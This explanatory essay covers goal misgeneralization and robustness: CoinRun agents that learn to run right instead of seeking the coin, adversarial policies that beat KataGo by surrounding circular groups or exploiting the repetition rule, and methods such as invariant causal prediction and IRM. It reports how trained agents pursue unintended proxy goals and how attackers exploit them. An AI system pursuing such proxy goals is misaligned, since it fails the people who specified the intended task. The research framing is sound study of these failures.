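Some biases are hard to guess in advance. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it generalized by color instead of shape, although training had given it no reason to prefer either.

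### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward.

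Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in the test levels. The agent still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but it appears to pursue the wrong goal.

The agent's score alone could have hidden the failure, since an agent running right often hits a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while an agent that could not see the coin collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

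A further test showed that "go right" was only one of several rules that training might have produced. The system has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same experience. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and every time kept going right, through the wall, instead of staying where the critic's estimates were highest.

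More varied training largely fixes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

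*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives in search of one that makes better use of rare but informative levels. The standard objective is to maximize the average score. If the coin moves in only one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most a thousandth of the attainable reward on average, and imperfect training may never correct this. The alternative is to minimize the largest regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the coin has a large regret in the level where the coin moves, however rare that level is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the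 standard method, though they did not always find a policy that minimizes the largest expected regret.

These remedies work by selection alone, since nobody has to inspect the agent's method. But a regret-based remedy can only pick from levels that the game's generator can produce. If the generator always puts the coin at the end, no choice of objective will help. A person who knows that the coin matters, not its position, can see that the generator should move the coin, so some human understanding enters through the design of the training conditions.

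### Circular groups in Go

The CoinRun agent was a small network trained on a narrow range of levels. Go is a good place to check whether a much stronger system, trained on far more experience, has similar gaps. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when enemy stones fill every point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations.

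Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

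The attacker plays badly in every other respect, and amateurs beat it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

The network may have learned a shortcut. KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local procedure that fails on large groups. In ordinary games this procedure would nearly always agree with the rules of capture, so self-play would do little to change it. A human beginner learns the definition of capture, which applies to groups of any shape, including rings.

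Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developers had begun starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with circular groups.
- Tseng and colleagues put another copy through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it.
- They also trained a new program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view from small patches.

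The first two repairs worked well against attacks the program had already faced, but none of the three held up against newly trained attackers. When the defended programs examined 65,536 positions per move, circular attacks won 56% of games against the KataGo trained on special positions, 42% against the copy from the nine rounds and 78% against the transformer. The new attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to a human and make the position no harder for one to defend, but the programs' defenses did not carry over from one variant to the next.

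This result is less encouraging than CoinRun's. The CoinRun agent learned to seek coins after training with only a few relocated coins, whereas KataGo trained on many circular positions and learned to handle only particular kinds. Its training had become more varied, but it still had not learned the general rule. The repairs did make KataGo harder to attack, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a full defense.

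They suggest self-play as a likely cause, since a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates that explanation. Its networks were trained on a million games between strong human players. On positions from 24 of the original attack games, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a convolutional network and 24% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, which shows that the network's design mattered. But the convolutional network often failed without any self-play, so imitating the moves of people who can read circular groups had not taught it to read them as those people do.

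At the end of 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cited the weakness as a known problem with a leading program. In August 2026 KataGo's main training run began moving to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Their announcements include no results on circular groups. The experiments by Ju and colleagues give reason to expect some improvement, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained raises doubt that the change will be enough.

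Hand-written knowledge has a mixed record in KataGo too. Earlier programs often misread ladders, which are zigzag chases that beginners learn to follow. KataGo's network receives a hand-engineered input that marks stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, and Wang and colleagues credit KataGo's modifications with protecting it from some known weaknesses. Another input marks moves that are illegal because they would repeat an earlier position. Tseng and colleagues still found an attack that exploits this rule, so supplying correct knowledge did not ensure that the network used it. The attack leads KataGo to give away two stones, after which the rule forbids it to recapture. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

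Go strongly supports the second premise, because it shows that a program can get superhuman results with a rule that fails on positions amateurs can read. It supports the claim that human methods are more robust overall less strongly. Nobody has trained an attacker for millions of games against a frozen copy of a human player, and people who lose to a trick can change their play before the next game. In ordinary games, KataGo also beats every human who uses the understood method.

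### What low regret across many shifts requires

If the problem is narrow training conditions, wide enough conditions might force a system to learn causes without anyone inspecting its method. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. It is the strongest reply to the argument for endorsed methods.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score, or utility, $U$. A causal model governs the environment. Someone then changes the environment by a local intervention, which alters one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others, such as setting it to a constant or adding five to it. The changes also include mixtures, in which chance decides which of several interventions takes place. Suppose that for every such shift $\sigma$ the agent's policy $\pi_\sigma$ has a regret of at most $\delta$:

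$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta,$$

where $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best possible policy after the shift. Then it is possible to work out, from the agent's decisions alone, an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. For each variable $V_i$ with direct causes $\mathrm{pa}_i$, the reconstructed probabilities $P'$ satisfy

$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \leq \gamma(\delta).$$

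The bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

A simplified medical case shows why decisions reveal so much. An agent can flag a patient as ill, gaining 1 point if the patient is ill and losing 1 if not, or do nothing and score 0. Exposure to a toxin causes illness with an unknown probability $q$. Someone exposes the patient with probability $p$ and otherwise ensures the patient is healthy. The agent knows $p$ but can't observe the patient. The chance of illness is $pq$, so flagging scores $2pq - 1$ on average and is worthwhile when $p$ exceeds $1/(2q)$. If a perfect agent starts flagging at $p = 0.625$, an onlooker can infer that $q = 0.8$. If $q$ is 0.8 but the agent may have a regret of up to 0.1, it could switch a little early or late, and the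 onlooker's estimate could be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.89.

Other interventions show the direction of causation. Setting a symptom reading by hand would not change a perfect agent's decision to flag an unseen patient, because the reading does not cause the illness. Richens and Everitt's proof uses a systematic search for such switching points. They tested the approach on 1,000 simulated environments. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

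The theorem's assumptions limit how it applies to real systems. The agent must do well under interventions on all the environment's variables, including ones it can't observe. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine its score, so the theorem covers diagnosis but not treatment or playing Go. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the theorem need not hold in finely tuned cases. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has happened. This assumption strengthens the result because adapting to an unannounced shift is at least as hard.

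"Learned a causal model" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, not that the agent represents causes internally or reasons with them. A lookup table with the right decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions change their surroundings. An agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and an algorithm can recover those probabilities from its behavior. The result does not hold for agents that consider only the next step, because they can act perfectly without this knowledge. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this work to robust decisions under uncertainty.

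These theorems undermine any claim that only human-approved methods can capture causes. A system selected purely for its results would have to contain causal knowledge if its results were good under enough different conditions. But the theorems don't show that training on varied data will produce this robustness, and Richens and Everitt say explicitly that a simple reward may not be enough. An agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. For instance, data on illness and symptoms from a single hospital, however plentiful, generally fit both a model in which illness causes symptoms and one in which symptoms cause illness.

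A developer also can't easily find out whether the theorem applies to a given system, because that would require checking the system's regret across all the shifts, including those nobody has thought of. KataGo looked robust for years before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against it. The argument for endorsed methods is mainly about conditions nobody has been able to test, and the theorem offers no assurance about those.

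Richens and Everitt suggest a way to combine selection with understanding. If a controller is robust enough, people could in principle extract a causal model from it and study that. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but, according to one evaluation, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold. Extraction would let people select a method first and decide afterwards whether to endorse it, though practical algorithms for extracting causal models from large systems remain future work.

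### Selection and the success of science

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about theories. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true. Their main argument, which *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* defends, is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Bas van Fraassen answered in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that selection is enough to explain this success. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones that remain are those that have succeeded, whether or not they are true.

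Realists such as Peter Lipton reply that this explains past success but gives no reason to expect success in new cases. Likewise, selection explains why Langosco and colleagues ended up with a CoinRun agent that reached coins in training. But to predict what it would do when the coin moved, they needed to know what in the agent had produced those results.

The reply is too strong if "new cases" includes fresh examples from the same conditions. Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier on 10,000 new pictures chosen at random under those conditions. By a standard statistical bound, the error rate on that sample will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate at least 95% of the time, whatever rule the classifier uses. Past success on a random sample is therefore a good reason to expect more success, even if nobody understands the rule. The guarantee no longer holds when the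 conditions change, and Lipton's objection then applies in full.

Philosophers disagree about whether the realist and selectionist explanations compete. According to *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science*, Wray treats them as rivals and Lee treats them as complementary. The paper objects that Lee's view assumes the realist explanation is true. For trained networks, the complementary view seems right. Selection explains why developers have a network that scores well, and the network's internal rule explains how it does so. That rule may not be the intended one, which an experimenter can often check with a test such as moving the coin.

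Realists have also tried to restrict their claim to theories that predict new kinds of phenomena, since selection on known results can't account for those successes. But some false theories have made such predictions. Augustin Fresnel's theory treated light as waves in an ether that does not exist, and it correctly predicted a bright spot at the center of a round object's shadow. Success under new conditions is therefore good evidence that a method has captured something stable, but the stable part may be narrower than the explanation people give for it.

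## Learning invariant predictors and causal variables from data

The exposure rule was available in the toxin example because someone had already specified the causal diagram. Developers seldom have such a diagram, but they often have data from several environments, which can replace part of it. If the target's mechanism is the same in every environment, as the worst-case theorem assumes, an algorithm can discard any relation that differs between hospitals and consider only those that remain.

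### Testing every subset of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning into a procedure for data that come as a list of variables. For every subset $S$ of the inputs, invariant causal prediction tests the hypothesis that a single equation fits all environments:

$$H_{0,S}: \quad Y^e = X_S^e\,\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X_S^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

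Here $\gamma$ holds the coefficients, and $\varepsilon^e$ is the residual, the part of the target that the equation leaves unexplained. Both the coefficients and the distribution $F$ of the residual must be the same in every environment. A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance everywhere. The procedure rejects the subsets that fail at a chosen significance level $\alpha$, and reports only the inputs that belong to every remaining subset:

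$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S:\ H_{0,S}\ \text{not rejected}} S.$$

Suppose that two hospitals treat patients for the toxin, and that the variance of exposure is 10 at the first and 40 at the second. Nothing else differs. There are four subsets to test:

| Inputs used | Best rule, first hospital | Best rule, second hospital | Mean squared errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average severity | Average severity | 20 and 50 | Reject |
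| Exposure | $X_1$ | $X_1$ | 10 and 10 | Keep |
| Reading | $0.952\,X_2$ | $0.980\,X_2$ | 0.95 and 0.98 | Reject |
| Both | $\tfrac{1}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}X_2$ | $\tfrac{1}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}X_2$ | 0.91 and 0.91 | Keep |

The combined rule passes because both hospitals use equally good instruments, so nothing in these data shows that the reading could become unreliable. The last step still excludes the reading, because the procedure reports only inputs that belong to both surviving subsets, and exposure is the only one that does.

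The intersection also gives the procedure its guarantee. If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes, the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever $S^*$ survives, the intersection can't contain anything outside it, so

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee limits false claims, but the procedure can still miss causes. The two rules for the reading in the table are so similar that telling them apart takes several hundred patients at each hospital. With fewer patients, the reading alone might pass as a subset. The passing subsets would then have no input in common, and the procedure would report nothing. It would also report nothing if the data came from a single environment, or if the hospitals differed only in their instruments, because severity would then have the same distribution at both and the empty subset would pass.

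Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise and unlimited data, the procedure finds every direct cause if each input has an environment in which someone intervened on that input alone. Two environments are enough if the second changes the noise in all the inputs at once, by independent random amounts. The procedure can be run without knowing which variables an intervention affected. In simulations with 100 settings, its rate of false claims stayed at or below the intended 5%, while the rates of the other methods reached 40% and more. It was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

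People still have to divide the data into environments, and some divisions are harmful. Merging two environments by mistake only makes causes harder to find. It is worse to divide patients by something the illness affects, such as later admission to intensive care. Patients with the same exposure would then differ in severity between the two groups, so exposure would fail the test even though it is the true cause. A change in the target's own mechanism or an unrecorded cause can have the same effect.

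A test on yeast gives some idea of how well the method works when its assumptions hold only roughly. The data recorded the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues used the method to predict which genes affect which others. They tested each prediction on the strain that lacked the first gene, after leaving that strain out of the data used to make the prediction. Six of the eight predictions they could check were right, compared with 9.2% for random guesses. The other methods they tried got at most two of their top eight right. When they relaxed the requirement that a model fit the data well, 9 of 21 predictions were right, which is still far better than chance but too few to rely on.

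The number of subsets the method must consider doubles with each additional input. Peters and colleagues looked for causes of finishing a bachelor's degree among 13 attributes of 4,739 American pupils, which gave them $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets to consider. For the yeast genes, they first had to narrow the candidate causes to ten per gene. A small photograph has hundreds of pixels, and no subset of them causes anything that a developer wants to predict.

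### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for inputs such as pixels. It does not choose among given variables. A network $\Phi$ computes new features from the input, and a final predictor $w$ turns the features into an answer. Training looks for features on which the same final predictor is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

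$\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $R^e(w \circ \Phi)$ is the average error in environment $e$ of the rule that applies $\Phi$ and then $w$. The first part promotes accuracy and is by itself empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary training that pools all the data. The second part enforces invariance by requiring that no other final predictor $\bar w$ do better than $w$ in any of these environments, given the same features.

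This condition is weaker than the test of residuals. Suppose that exposure and the noise in severity both have variance 10 at one hospital and 20 at another. The residuals of the exposure rule, $\hat Y = X_1$, then have different variances at the two hospitals, so invariant causal prediction rejects the rule. IRM can keep it, because it is the best rule based on exposure at both hospitals.

The objective is hard to optimize because it contains one optimization problem inside another. To check a candidate $\Phi$, an algorithm must find the best final predictor for each environment, and every small change to $\Phi$ alters all these predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between $w$ and the best predictor in each environment. However, this penalty does not shrink to zero as the features approach the invariant solution, because as $\Phi$ scales the symptom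 reading down toward zero, the best final predictor scales it back up.

Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes the final predictor and trains only the features:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient at that value, written $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$, is the rate at which the error in environment $e$ would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in any of them. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for nonzero gradients, and with $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ordinary training.

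For the two hospitals, the calculation is short. Take any rule $\hat Y = aX_1 + bX_2$, write $c$ for $a + b$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that differs between the hospitals. The gradient is

$$2\left\{\sigma^2\left[c(c-1) + b(b-1)\right] + b^2\right\}.$$

At one hospital, many rules make this zero, including the combined rule. For it to be zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, the square bracket and $b^2$ must each be zero, so the reading gets no weight and $a$ is either 0 or 1. The error term is lower at $a = 1$, which is the exposure rule, so the algorithm finds the cause from two environments without a diagram.

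### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that even a model that recognized every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They colored each digit red or green to match its label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. Color therefore predicted the label better than the digit's shape did in training. In the test environment, the color matched in only 10% of cases, so a model that relied on it would usually be wrong.

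| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the comparison favored IRM. Its settings, including $\lambda$, were chosen by a random search for the network with the best worst-case accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. A developer can't tune a model this way for an unknown hospital. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with a squared-error loss, IRMv1 networks usually had a much lower test loss than ERM networks. However, the IRMv1 network that looked best on the training environments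 did worse in the test than a constant prediction halfway between the two labels.

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues proposed a variant called risk extrapolation, which penalizes the variance of the average error across environments. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on color is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large enough penalty therefore favors the shape rule.

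The same penalty fails at the two hospitals. The exposure rule has errors of 10 and 20 because the illness is noisier at the second hospital. The combined rule fitted at the first hospital has errors of 0.91 and 0.99, which are both smaller and more even, so risk extrapolation would choose it over the exposure rule, which uses the cause. IRM and risk extrapolation depend on different quantities staying constant, and a developer has to know which one does.

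### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* when IRM succeeds with unlimited data and computing power. In their model, each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, some stable features whose relation to the label never changes, and $d_e$ unstable features whose averages and spread depend on the environment. The algorithm receives only a mixture of these features.

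If the mixture is linear, IRM's best solution is the invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training environments, except in finely tuned cases. When there are $d_e$ or fewer and the environments' averages are linearly independent, the best solution instead relies on unstable features and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

IRM can accept a combination of unstable features if it is trained in too few environments. Suppose that in one country the greenness of the ground averages 2 for cows and the brightness of the sky averages 1, on a scale where the averages for camels are the negatives of those for cows. In a second country the averages for cows are 1 and 2. Each feature has a different relation to the label in the two countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both. If the features also vary equally around their averages, the sum satisfies IRM's condition.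 In a new country where the averages for cows are $-2$ and $-1$, a rule based on the sum would mistake cows for camels and camels for cows. If training also included a country with averages of 3 and 1, the sum would average 4 there and fail the condition, and no other combination of the two features would satisfy it in all three training countries.

Each environment thus removes one way of combining unstable features. Colored MNIST looks favorable by this count, since it has two training environments and color is its only unstable feature. For photographs in general, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect unstable features to far outnumber environments. They also prove that with fewer environments than the threshold, some rules built entirely on unstable features satisfy IRM's condition and can perform better than the invariant predictor in training. Arjovsky and colleagues had also given a guarantee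 for linear models, but it required more environments and did not cover what happens with fewer.

When the mixture is non-linear, having enough training environments no longer guarantees an invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a counterexample by drawing a ball around the typical unstable features of each training environment. Their predictor uses only stable features inside the balls and all features outside them, as ERM would. Almost all training cases fall inside, so the predictor looks invariant and its gradient penalty is exponentially small in $d_e$. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost every case falls outside. If the unstable features' correlation with the label has also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

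The proof shows that this predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Training real networks may produce something smoother. But nothing in the objective steers training away from this predictor, and telling it apart from the true invariant predictor would take an exponential number of examples. This is underspecification again, in an objective designed to avoid unstable correlations. The theorem doesn't rule out success when the training environments cover most of the possible conditions, but then ERM should do about as well. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the same failures affect several alternatives to IRM, including risk extrapolation.

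### What the gradient penalty overlooks

IRMv1 can also fail with a single unstable feature and plenty of environments. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and color, each either $+1$ or $-1$. In their example, the shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the color matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The invariant predictor outputs $+0.8$ or $-0.8$, depending only on the shape.

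For a squared error, the condition behind IRMv1 is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\left[(\Phi(X) - Y)\,\Phi(X)\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

This is one number per environment, averaged over all inputs, so opposite mistakes can cancel. The solution that meets the condition with the lowest training error outputs 0.96 when shape and color both indicate $+1$, and 0.29 when shape indicates $+1$ and color indicates $-1$. It is overconfident when the two clues agree and underconfident when they disagree. These errors cancel whatever the strength of the correlation with color, so adding environments doesn't rule this solution out. It remains the preferred solution however many environments are added, as long as the color matches more than about 72% of the time in each.

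Kamath and colleagues then compared the predictors in an environment where the color matches the label only 10% of the time. The average loss, measured as half the squared error, was 0.18 for the invariant predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the solution that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows. So the invariance penalty made the rule depend on color more than ordinary training did. All three predictors still choose the label that the shape indicates, so their losses differ only because their confidence differs. With real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the penalty didn't help, but it also didn't do the harm calculated for a perfect optimizer.

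The original two-level objective handles this example correctly, because it requires the best prediction for each combination of features to be the same in every environment, not just on average over the combinations. But it is fragile, because samples from two environments never agree exactly, even if the underlying relation is identical. In one calculation, Kamath and colleagues shifted the frequencies in three environments by half a percentage point or less, as sampling might, and only the useless predictor that always outputs zero met the strict version of IRMv1's condition. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, but there is no established way to choose it without looking at the test environment.

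They also asked when an invariance found in training extends to unseen environments. When the inputs and labels take finitely many values, two training environments are almost always enough if the probabilities vary analytically with some underlying quantity, which roughly means that their behavior over any small range determines their behavior everywhere. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the relation can change direction just outside the range they cover.

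### Why no single constraint works for every shift

IRM requires the relation between features and target to be the same in every environment. Other methods require the features to have the same distribution in every environment, either overall or among cases with the same label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no fixed constraint of this kind is right for every shift. The right constraint depends on how a nuisance attribute, such as color, came to be associated with the label.

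In Colored MNIST, the label determines the color, so shape and color are associated through the label. A network forced to make its features independent of color would have to discard information about shape. The constraint should instead require features to be independent of color among digits with the same label.

The opposite case could also arise in a hospital. Suppose that frailty makes the illness worse, and that frail patients tend to go to a clinic with a particular scanner. Exposure to the toxin is unrelated to the scanner, so the features should be independent of the scanner overall. But among equally ill patients, those from that clinic will on average have had less exposure, because frailty accounts for part of their illness. Requiring independence among patients with the same severity would therefore penalize exposure, the true cause.

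Kaur and colleagues compared constraints on photographs of toys in which the lighting was associated with the type of toy. The right constraint gave 85.4% accuracy in the new environment, and three wrong ones gave between 72.7% and 79.7%. Even the wrong constraints did better here than ERM, which has no constraint and got 65.5%, but accuracy fell below 40% as the weight on a wrong constraint increased. On Colored MNIST, their method with the right constraint reached 70.4%, close to the ceiling of 75%. IRM reached only 50.0% in their experiments, well below the figure Arjovsky and colleagues had reported. When both the color and the angle of the digits shifted, every existing method scored below 50%, and theirs scored 54.1%.

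Their method requires knowing how each attribute is related to the label. They show that this can sometimes be inferred from data, but that in general the three ways an attribute can become associated with the label can't be told apart from data alone, so a person has to specify which one applies. They consider this a modest requirement, since it is easier to say how one attribute relates to the label than to draw a whole causal diagram.

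*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm meant to automate the choice of causal structure. It compares environments to decide which of three structures produced the data. In simulations with three environments and ten features, its accuracy rose from 68% with 500 samples to 95% with 5,000. This reduces what people must specify, but they still supply the list of three structures, and the simulated data always came from a structure on the list.

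### Recovering the causal variables themselves

The goal of IRM is only to find features that predict well everywhere. Causal representation learning has the more ambitious goal of recovering the causal variables behind pixels or text, along with the diagram that connects them. People could then apply the theory of transportability or the test of subsets to a photograph as if someone had measured its contents.

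Observation alone can't achieve this, even with unlimited data. Suppose that a red lamp and a blue lamp light a scene, and that their brightnesses $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary independently with standard normal distributions. Define two other quantities:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The first measures overall brightness and the second the balance between red and blue. Like the lamps, they are independent and standard normal, and they completely determine every picture. Pictures alone therefore give a learner no basis for choosing the lamps over this pair or infinitely many others.

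Interventions can distinguish the two descriptions. If someone turns up the red lamp and leaves the blue one alone, only one variable changes in the first description, but both brightness and balance change in the second. A learner that knows the intervention affected a single causal variable can therefore rule out the second description. This inference uses the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds here because the experimenter chose to change only one lamp.

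Buchholz and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2023, which Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, describe and put to the test. The theorem concerns hidden variables $z$ and observations $x$ that satisfy

$$z = Az + \varepsilon, \qquad x = f(z),$$

where the matrix $A$ contains the direct effects of the variables on one another, with no cycles, and $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise. The mixing function $f$ may be non-linear, but it must be deterministic and must never turn two different states into the same observation. The learner needs data from the undisturbed system and, for each hidden variable, from an environment in which someone intervened on that variable alone. The data then determine the hidden variables and their causal diagram, except for the order of the variables and the units in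 which they come.

These are strong conditions. The causal relations must be linear, and someone must be able to intervene on each variable separately before anyone knows what the variables are. Theorists have been relaxing such assumptions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) studies identifiability without assuming a particular form for the mixing function. Gamella and colleagues argue that theory is no longer the only obstacle, and their experiment supports this claim.

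### A test with lamps and polarizers

Gamella and colleagues used a light tunnel. A lamp with red, green and blue elements shines through two rotating polarizers onto a camera, while sensors measure the light and the angles of the polarizers. A computer sets the three colors and the two angles, so the causal variables are known exactly. An ordinary neural network trained on labeled examples can recover all five variables from the images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

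They chose one method from each of three families. For the method of Buchholz and colleagues, they generated the five settings from a linear Gaussian model and intervened on each in turn, as the theorem requires. This gave 60,000 pictures from six environments. They scored the recovered variables by their correlation with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.285 on the real pictures and 0.891 on pictures from a simple simulator of the tunnel. The main difference is that the real lamp flickers and the real camera adds noise, so $f$ is not deterministic. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to such noise.

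The other two methods did no better on simulated pictures than on real ones, so noise does not explain their failures. One compares different kinds of measurement of the same scene and looks for what they share. It recovered the colors but not the angles of the polarizers, even though it received sensor readings that gave each angle almost directly. The other, which learns from sequences of interventions over time, failed to separate the variables at all. Gamella and colleagues tried many settings and reproduced the methods' published results on synthetic data, but they can't rule out that another network design would have worked.

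Even the good score on simulated pictures may be inflated. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that each metric it examines for judging recovered variables fails in at least one common situation. If the true variables are correlated with one another, the correlation score can reach 0.97 for representations that have not identified them. The settings in the light tunnel were correlated by design. This flaw inflates scores, so it does not cast doubt on the low score on real pictures.

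The tunnel is about as easy a test for these methods as a physical system can provide. It has five variables, the law governing its polarizers is known, and the experimenter can set every control. Failure there is a good reason to doubt that a method would work on hospital scans, though success would not have shown that it does.

### Paying for invariance with data or knowledge

To find stable relations, developers need varied data or prior knowledge, not just a larger dataset. The theorems require a lot of variation, either more environments than unstable features (for linear IRM) or a separate intervention on every hidden variable. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the usual practice of shuffling data from all sources together makes the problem harder, because it erases the record of what varied.

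Using prior knowledge can take far less work than learning an invariant predictor from data. The most accurate network in the test environment of Colored MNIST was given grayscale images. It was trained in the ordinary way, without the division into environments, and it beat IRM by six points because someone who knew that color was irrelevant had removed it. Similarly, a dermatologist who knows that colleagues drew the ink marks in the skin photographs could ask for them to be cropped out.

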